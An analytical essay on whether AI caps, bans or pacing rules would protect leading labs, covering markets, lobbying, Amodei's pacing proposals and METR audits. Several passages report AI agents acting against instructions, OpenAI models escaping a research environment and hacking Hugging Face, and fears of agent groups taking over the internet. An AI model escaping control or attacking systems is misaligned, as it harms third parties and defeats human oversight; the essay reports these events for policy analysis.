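A company that catches up technically still has to win customers. Mozilla calculated that the best open model trailed the closed leader by only three index points and cost 60% as much, yet few American companies had switched. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, tracks its customers' AI spending and reports in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that only 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used the platforms that offer open and Chinese models. Of those, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The data understates the use of open models because it misses businesses that run them on their own machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not lost many customers to open models.

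Customers also supply data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes training directly on users' feedback as an area where closed laboratories could pull ahead of open models. A cap would limit how capable the model could become, but the leading company could still use the feedback to make its product suit customers better. It would also keep its brand and its larger supply of chips, which would let it serve more people at busy times.

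Trade secrets would lose some of their value under a cap because nobody could use them to build a stronger model, but they would still help a company run the same model more cheaply. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep making models cheaper to run even during a complete pause, so a company that was good at this could undercut rivals whose models were also at the cap.

Customers aren't completely locked in, though. By 10 June 2026 OpenAI was offering businesses two free months of Codex, its coding agent, and a one-click switching tool if they left a rival's product. Anthropic responded within hours by raising the usage limits on its own coding agent by 50%, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). Neither company would have done this if customers found it very hard to leave.

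A cap would take away the leaders' chance to keep selling models that nobody else has. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, says in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a frontier model is enormously expensive to train and that its developer earns back a significant part of the cost in the few months after release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government delays, because each week of delay shortens that period. A cap would have a more lasting effect, since after the last permitted model there would be no new period of high margins.

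To illustrate what his argument implies with invented figures, suppose Leader earns $2 billion a month from a model nobody has matched, but only $500 million a month once Challenger has matched it, and that each new model costs $4 billion to develop.

- With no limit, Leader releases a model every four months and always stays ahead. It earns $24 billion a year, spends $12 billion on development and keeps $12 billion.
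- Under a ceiling, it earns $2 billion a month for four months and $500 million a month after that, with nothing to spend on new models. It keeps $12 billion in the first year and $6 billion in every later year.
- At half speed, it releases a model every eight months, and each stays unmatched for all eight. It still earns $24 billion a year but spends only $6 billion, so it keeps $18 billion.

On these numbers, Leader would like a speed limit best and a permanent ceiling least. But if each model cost more than $6 billion, even the ceiling would eventually leave Leader better off than the race, because the race would cost more than the high margins brought in. The example also ignores customers who would spend less because AI was improving more slowly. Their lower spending would make both limits less attractive to Leader.

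### The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June 2026

No government has yet capped frontier models, but a US export-control order took two of the best off the market for nearly three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed on sale. The government lifted the order, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

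This order limited only the leader, so under the model above it should, if anything, have helped rivals more than an equal cap would. But it limited what Anthropic could sell, and the company could keep developing new models. The order was also very short. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was issued, so few businesses could have come to depend on the model.

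Investors expected at least one challenger to benefit. On the morning of 15 June, shares in Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rose by 34%. Eastmoney's *大模型概念港股异动 Anthropic退场智谱接棒* (2026) attributed the rise to both the order and Zhipu's release of a new model, GLM-5.2. Shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were down 1% at the same time. By 18 June, according to Huxiu's *Claude Fable5被禁引市场分化* (2026), Zhipu had gained 91% since the withdrawal and MiniMax 25%. JPMorgan had meanwhile raised its target price for Zhipu and cut the one for MiniMax. Because all this happened in the same week, the share prices can't show how much of Zhipu's gain came from Anthropic's trouble.

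There is little sign that customers followed. In Ramp's figures for June, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while the share paying OpenAI fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Anthropic's share rose again in July, to 43.5%, after the models had returned. Ramp counts a business as a customer whatever it spends, so these figures would not show if a business kept its Claude subscription but moved most of its work elsewhere.

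Spending data from another card company, Slash, is weak evidence for the opposite. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that OpenAI received 49.9% of Slash customers' AI spending in June and Anthropic 47.6%. Anthropic's share then rose to 67.9% in July. Slash says Anthropic retook the lead, so some customers may have left in June and come back. But total AI spending in the same data fell by 39% from May to June and more than doubled in July, and a few large bills can change the shares a lot. OpenAI's free offer, which began before the withdrawal, could also explain some of the change.

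Anthropic kept growing over the summer, despite anything it lost in June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. OpenAI's revenue also grew quickly, but the newspaper linked this to the July launch of GPT-5.6.

The withdrawal may have done so little damage partly because most customers were buying other models. Even in July, when Fable 5 was back on sale, it made up only 8% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8. Willison thinks Fable's price put people off. The spending figures count against Ball's argument, at least if it is applied only to the most capable model, because Anthropic was earning much more from a less capable one.

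## How have the leading AI companies responded to proposed bans?

Since 2023 the leading companies have rejected most proposals to halt frontier development, accepted a few on conditions that nobody had met, and not responded to the rest. Advocates of a ban cite this as evidence that a ban would not benefit these companies. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because no ban has come close to becoming law and the companies have lobbied mostly on much milder rules.

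### The pause letter of March 2023

Elon Musk was one of more than 1,100 early signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter that asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Other signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Mostaque's company made an image generator that competed with OpenAI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer also signed, but The Decoder found nobody from OpenAI on the list at that point.

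The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that systems already on the market could stay in use, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 for six months while nobody was allowed to surpass it.

Altman rejected the pause, telling an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that OpenAI wasn't training a successor to GPT-4, and in May he told the Senate that it had no plans to start within six months. By his own account, the pause would have barely affected OpenAI's plans. It would have mattered more to Google. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) predicted that Google would finish Gemini, its most powerful system yet, later that year.

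Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wouldn't commit to a pause either. When an interviewer asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that he saw no effective way to do it "without getting governments involved", according to Fortune (2023). Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn that the debate was helpful but took no side. LeCun, at Meta, said he disagreed with the letter's premise.

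Some critics already thought a pause would help the companies that were declining it. Ng called a government-imposed pause "anti-competitive". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". If he is right, each company might have welcomed a halt that bound everyone, but could not stop alone without falling behind. Their refusal of a voluntary pause would then be weak evidence of how they would fare under a compulsory one.

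In May 2023 Altman and many other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter did sign a 22-word statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement, which Fortune (2023) printed in full, contains no call to stop anything. PauseAI argues that the companies were late and reluctant to discuss extinction. Scientists and activists had been warning of it since the early 2000s, while OpenAI first mentioned it as a company in May 2023, and businesses normally play down the dangers of what they sell. That is a fair answer to the charge that the companies invented the fear, but it does not show whether they would gain from a ban.

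### California's SB 1047

The companies' next big fight was over SB 1047, a safety and liability bill rather than a ban, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if they failed to do so and a catastrophe followed.

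OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules instead. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Meta objected that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

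Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster instead of enforcing precautions in advance, and to drop the proposed new regulator. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Musk said it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill, even though his own AI company, xAI, would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI labs also urged Newsom to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

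SB 1047 would have done little to protect incumbents. It would have placed no obligations on a challenger that couldn't afford a $100 million training run, so it would have raised the leaders' costs more than those of small rivals. Almost any theory would therefore predict the leaders' opposition, which doesn't show how they would treat a rule that burdened small firms. Anthropic's request that California not set up a new regulator is more informative, because a company hoping for the kind of gatekeeper that protected the airlines would have been unlikely to make it. By 2026 Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, so the company evidently no longer objects to regulators in general.

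### State laws and election money in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models. In May, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. He had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier.

The House of Representatives voted that month to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft urged the Senate to agree, according to the Financial Times. Amodei publicly disagreed, calling the measure "far too blunt an instrument" and asking for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

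This episode fits the regulatory moat theory poorly. Complying with fifty different sets of state rules is a fixed cost that burdens small firms most, so an incumbent that wanted to hurt its rivals would have let the states regulate. But the large companies may just have valued their own savings more than any harm to challengers.

They and their investors also put money into elections. The best-known recipient is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns). The Decoder reported that it had raised more than $100 million from technology investors and AI firms to resist regulation. The fund warned of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". Its main backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated as an individual, and Andreessen's venture capital firm, two years after Andreessen accused the big companies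 of wanting a government-protected cartel.

Meta set up its own super PACs. Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

Around the same time, OpenAI alleged that competitors worth billions might be funding the advocacy groups that criticised it. Sneha Revanur, founder of one such group, Encode, called any such suggestion "false and a distraction". OpenAI apparently thought its rivals could plausibly gain from stricter rules for OpenAI, the opposite of what critics of a ban assume.

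### From the Statement on Superintelligence to the Sanders-Casar bill

None of the people who run the leading laboratories, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk, signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and at least one OpenAI researcher, who signed as an individual. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, when he had no competitive model of his own, but by late 2025 his company xAI was among the leaders. His change fits the idea that challengers favor a cap more than incumbents do, though the Statement also asked for much more than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

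Several AI company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects their remarks. In December 2025, Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and in February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition.

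That same month, Anthropic loosened a promise of its own. The law firm Cravath (2026) noted that the company would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous work on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A leader that is well ahead has time to wait, but it may lose its lead by stopping alone when a rival is close behind.

In August, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg asking them to pause AI development. He reminded them that each of their companies had said it would stop if its systems became too risky to control (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). Zuckerberg was promoting superintelligence at the time (Combs, *Bernie Sanders warns tech entrepreneurs over dangers of unregulated AI*, 2026).

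The companies' employees have responded more clearly to the Sanders-Casar bill than the companies have. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Brockman said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. A ban with a broad definition of superintelligence could have threatened Astra. Neither Axios nor *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported a response from any leading company.

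Cappelletti reported endorsements from employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he wasn't speaking for his employer, supported a ban "for the foreseeable future". These endorsements show that some people inside the companies want a ban for reasons unrelated to protecting market share, but they don't show what executives and shareholders think.

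The firmest early opposition came from outside the AI companies. The think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" on the day the bill was announced. The companies' silence is poor evidence of whether they supported or opposed the bill. They had little need to attack it, because it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and President Trump was resisting much weaker rules. Attacking it would also have been awkward for executives who had themselves been warning of catastrophe.

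### Lawsuits that name particular companies

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair competition and cite the companies' own warnings about their technology. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

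This suit would be much harsher on incumbents than a general ban. An order against the five companies would directly help challengers by leaving Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer free to continue. The five therefore have good reason to fight it, even if a ban on everyone would benefit them.

In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had already paused training its most capable models, would not resume until they had more safeguards, and wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". DuPont had likewise preferred a rule on CFCs that applied to everyone. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI and asked for an order against self-improving models unless the company could ensure that they shared human values. OpenAI did not respond to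 requests for comment on those suits.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build it safely.

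Amodei goes further with the word "undesirable" than Pichai did in 2023 or Hassabis did in January 2026, since both objected mainly to stopping while others carried on. A treaty that China signed and inspectors could verify would remove his first reason but not the other two. He therefore seems to oppose even a ban that bound everyone, at least while he thinks safe development is possible. He does want to slow down, however, and asks for legislation to do so.

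The companies' positions compare as follows.

| Company | Pause letter, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | Overriding state laws, 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Halting development, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman criticised it | Against | In favour | Altman did not sign | Paused some training itself; wants rules for the whole industry |
| Google | Pichai would not commit | Against | In favour | Hassabis did not sign | Hassabis would support a pause if everyone joined |
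| Anthropic | Took no side | Asked for changes, then cautiously positive | Against a ten-year moratorium | Amodei did not sign | Amodei rejects stopping or pausing |
| Meta | LeCun disagreed with it | Against | In favour | Zuckerberg did not sign | Zuckerberg promotes superintelligence |
| xAI, later part of SpaceX | Musk signed as it was starting | Musk in favour | No prominent position | Musk did not sign | Musk would slow AI if he could |

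### Does opposition mean that a ban would hurt them?

This is strong evidence against the claim that the leading companies want a ban. None has endorsed one, and the head of Anthropic, which has supported more regulation than its competitors, rejects even a pause. Critics who suspect a plot to shut down competition would have a better case arguing that the leaders want licences. But the companies have not supported licences consistently. Altman, for example, changed his mind about approval requirements.

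A ban could make a leading company safer from its rivals but also poorer. Suppose that without a ban, the company has a 60% chance of still being ahead in five years. Staying ahead would be worth $100 billion to it and falling behind would leave it with $10 billion, so its expected value is $64 billion. Now suppose a ban raises its chance of staying ahead to 95%, but being ahead is worth only $40 billion because the ban forbids the products that would have made the most money. If falling behind would still leave it with $10 billion, its expected value drops to $38.5 billion.

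Leader would fight this ban as hard as it could, even though the ban would entrench it. The numbers are invented, but the same thing could happen whenever a ban reduces the value of being in the lead by more than it improves the leader's chance of staying there. Lobbying shows what a company thinks a rule would do to its profits, while the objection to a ban is about how hard it would be for a challenger to replace the leader. A ban can make the leader harder to replace and still lower its profits.

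Companies also misjudge their interests. DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for years before it saw that it could profit from substitutes. An AI company that has never operated under a cap may underestimate or overestimate how much it would save on training and how long its customers would stay, so the possibility of error is not by itself a reason to think that a ban would help the company.

The companies also have different interests. Two of the best-known business signers of the 2023 letter ran companies that were behind OpenAI or just starting, as one would expect if a cap helps challengers catch up. But Google was also behind, and Pichai declined to sign. Meta had a particular reason to oppose SB 1047 because it was releasing its models' weights. When "the industry" is said to oppose a rule, one company may stand to gain from it and stay quiet, while another may object only to a single clause.

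Some of the opposition comes from concern about safety rather than profit. Amodei argues that Anthropic can move other companies towards safer practices, and that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead. An executive who believes that would resist a ban even if it were profitable for the company. Outsiders can't easily tell this belief from the commercial motive, because both are reasons to stay in the lead.

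A company may also fight a strict rule to get a mild one. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown. Executives would reject a ban and ask for pacing if they expected a shared speed limit to be the most profitable option and a permanent ceiling the least, as in the example of Leader's profits. Sincere executives who thought AI was dangerous but still worth building would do the same, so we can't tell from their position which kind they are.

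AI companies have risked little by opposing a ban. Altman risked nothing when he criticised a letter that nobody was going to enforce. Donations to super PACs are more convincing evidence because they cost the companies money. The donors were fighting safety duties and state laws, but a company that pays to avoid those would presumably pay more to avoid a ban. The donations are therefore reasonable evidence that the leaders expect a ban to cost them money. They are much weaker evidence about the start-ups and open-weight developers behind them, which might lose even more.

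## Are the companies' own calls to slow down an attempt to protect their position?

A company can oppose a ban and still want a milder rule that suits it. During 2026 the leading AI companies began asking for limits on how fast they improve their models, and critics called this an attempt at regulatory capture. This criticism is most plausible where the companies want permission to agree on a pace among themselves, or want audits that would also apply to small developers. It is least plausible for a limit that applies only to the best models, because the companies that have those models would lose part of their lead.

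### From a staff letter to draft legislation

The companies made these requests in response to events that summer, when AI began to speed up AI research and agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic acted against their instructions. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government legal power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. The company also suggested a global arrangement to slow or even pause development if the leading laboratories took part and could show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think the call was genuine. He said that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

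In July, OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Soon after, employees of the leading laboratories published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks for the tools a slowdown would need, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks so many people could sign because of this distinction. By an outside count, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

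On 12 September Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so researchers would have wasted the extra time. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the timing also suits Anthropic, which took no side on a pause when it was behind OpenAI and asked for a slowdown once it was ahead.

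*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all backed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis was more careful, saying the direction was correct but the details needed work. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman issued a memo, and Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *AI leaders beg* that nobody had passed a law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

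### What they ask for

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each laboratory, limits that companies in democratic countries would set together, and coordination with China.

The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes its main terms in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that the company's safety practices worked as described. The government could block a release, or training itself, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

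The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company finishes such a model on 1 March, it may sell the model as soon as it meets the other requirements, but its researchers may not use it to build a successor until at least 30 April. The wait slows the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. A ban on superintelligence would forbid the successor altogether if it was capable enough.

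The OpenAI memo comes closer to a cap. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and they want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system (one with the goals its makers intended) if it were far beyond human understanding. But their limits would rise over time, and both men assume that companies will build superintelligence, which campaigners want to ban.

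| Request | What it would require | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Government support for tools to pace development | Nothing yet |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Evaluators inside laboratories and a common pace | Nothing, though progress would slow |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary self-policing | Nothing by law |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Outside evaluation | A model that a court found imminently dangerous |
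| Amodei's second essay, November | Mandatory tests, evaluators and a waiting period | Any model the government blocked |
| Altman and Brockman's memo, November | Shared limits, raised as safeguards improve | Development past a threshold until a laboratory proved its safeguards |

A government power to block models resembles licensing, but it lets a developer proceed unless officials object, rather than making it wait for their approval. That is much easier for a start-up without contacts in Washington. Mandatory testing blurs this difference, because a developer that must wait for its test results is in practice waiting for permission.

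Officials would also have a lot of discretion. Amodei wants a well-defined process so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project supports stronger limits, thinks the science of risk assessment is too poor to avoid disputed judgments. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, a rule that would give officials less room to favour an incumbent.

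### Audits and small developers

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since October 2025, when he was President Trump's AI adviser. He now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. His main objection to the November plan is that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A large lab can spread the cost of one audit over all the customers of one model family. A firm that builds a separate small model for each of fifty clients might need fifty audits. Sacks wrote that the plan wouldn't work at all for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

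Whether the rules would cover those models depends on which computation the law counts. Most custom models are adaptations of a larger one, and adapting a model takes little computation. If the law counts only the computation that the adapting firm uses, very few custom models will come near 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Anthropic's leaked bill. If it also counts the training of the original model, a hospital that slightly changes a large open-weight model could exceed the threshold from the start. Congress could settle this in a sentence, but Sacks is right that poor wording would burden thousands of small firms.

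Amodei had already given his general answer in August, in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. Baker had said on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Anthropic denied Amodei had said this. Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation, capture and concentrated power as the same thing, when the effect depends on what a regulation contains. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than mobs do.

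He claimed that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and gave several examples. SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs. Anthropic wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. In Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, the limit would apply to the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He added that this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including developers of open-weight models.

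Most of this is accurate, but Amodei overstates the exemption in SB 53, which still requires basic disclosures from small companies that train very large models. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. Anthropic's own draft bill sets a lower compute threshold, so unless it also had a revenue exemption, it would cover companies that SB 53 does not. That would be hard to reconcile with what Amodei had written two months earlier.

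His promise to challengers also has a limit, because in the same post he supports testing open-weight models once they get closer to the frontier. This has a good safety reason, since a dangerous model is dangerous whoever releases it, but the lighter treatment would end just as a challenger became a threat to the leaders. An open-weight developer can't recall its model or control who modifies it, so it might then find the tests harder to pass than Anthropic would.

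Sacks predicted in August that an AI regulator would resemble the DMV, the state offices where Americans get driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in "long queues" for testing and approval, while China's developers faced no such delay. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replied that other industries manage with safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains find food regulations easier to follow than small restaurants do. The car industry is concentrated, but he doesn't think regulation is the main reason.

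The restaurant comparison shows that compliance costs needn't destroy competition when a market is otherwise cheap to enter. It applies less to frontier AI, where a newcomer needs enormous amounts of computing power. Cars are a better comparison, though Kahn offers no evidence on how much of that industry's concentration comes from its safety rules. In his August post, Amodei argues that AI concentrates power by its nature, even without regulation, because large models need so much computing power.

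### An agreement among rivals

If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court applying antitrust law might treat the agreement much like one to keep prices high. In a September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He also wrote that antitrust was a reason for the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least enable them.

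*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson in The Patriot Post, quotes Sacks's reply: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that the events looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's conclusion is not evidence of Anthropic's motives, but the worry about a cartel is serious. Cigarette makers also sought protection from antitrust law before the broadcast advertising ban, and the ban probably helped them.

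A common pace would make the race cheaper for the leaders, but developers who didn't join, possibly including every Chinese developer, could take advantage of it. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He accepts that democratic countries can't slow down by more than this lead without being overtaken by projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. An American-only agreement would therefore shrink the leaders' advantage over their strongest foreign challengers.

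But Amodei wants to combine an American agreement with continued restrictions on exports of AI chips to China, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports for restraining Chinese AI. If the leaders slow down together while export controls also slow Chinese developers, the order of the companies may hardly change. Critics would do better to press this point than to argue about Amodei's sincerity. He wants the controls for national security, and he may well be right, but they would protect Anthropic from competition either way.

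To make pacing work, a government might also restrict the open-weight models that American businesses download. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that most of the best of these models come from Chinese start-ups, and that some American companies use them to save money and to depend less on the frontier laboratories. Olson thinks many businesses would revolt against such a restriction.

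The cartel charge fits the November plan less well than the September essay. If Congress sets a waiting period, Anthropic and OpenAI don't need to agree on anything, because each is obeying the law. Amodei now writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A statute can still restrain competition, as the airline rules did, but legislators debate it in public and can amend it. If Congress grants an antitrust exemption for voluntary coordination, it could confine the exemption to safety limits, have officials attend the meetings, and publish what the companies agreed.

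### The evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei's September essay gave METR as one example of an organisation that could place evaluators inside the laboratories. METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and investigates incidents. Sacks objected that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". According to Olson, industry sceptics cite many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic and think rival companies could never accept METR as a judge. Olson adds that safety organisations often employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free in their research, and take money from funders who worry about human extinction.

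None of these ties proves bias. Few people can evaluate a frontier model without having worked near one, and an evaluator needs access to the models. A donor who fears extinction might also want METR to be harder on Anthropic. Erickson's column traces money from Anthropic investors to groups that campaign for AI safety, but not to METR.

Dave Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks METR would be too weak to check Anthropic. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quotes the writer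 SE Gyges, who says that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

The two criticisms have nearly opposite implications for competition. If METR favours Anthropic, as Sacks implies, its audits could hold back Anthropic's rivals, and making them compulsory would strengthen an incumbent. If METR is merely weak, every company could pass its audits easily, so they would do little to improve safety or to protect the leading companies from competition.

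METR's record so far can't settle which is true. It investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei cited its report when he described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". That shows METR will publish findings that embarrass a frontier company, but the company was Anthropic's main rival, so a better test is how METR treats Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had asked METR to review Anthropic's own incidents, in which its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation. A frank report on those incidents would be a better answer to Sacks than any statement about funding.

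The rules could also make METR's independence matter less. Karpf points out that supervisors inside banks have power only because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November plan would come closer to this arrangement by making access compulsory and having agencies or licensed organisations do the testing. Several licensed evaluators would be better than one, especially if the government, not the laboratory, chose which one examined a model. Some people with ties to Washington told Axios in September that they were thinking of setting up their own evaluation groups.

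### Anthropic's bill

Karpf wants more regulation, so he distrusts Anthropic for a different reason than Sacks does. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them whenever they get in the company's way. He agrees with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Timothy Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

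A month later, the leaked bill gave these critics some evidence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how hard it would have been to stop a model under the bill. The danger would have had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could have acted instead.

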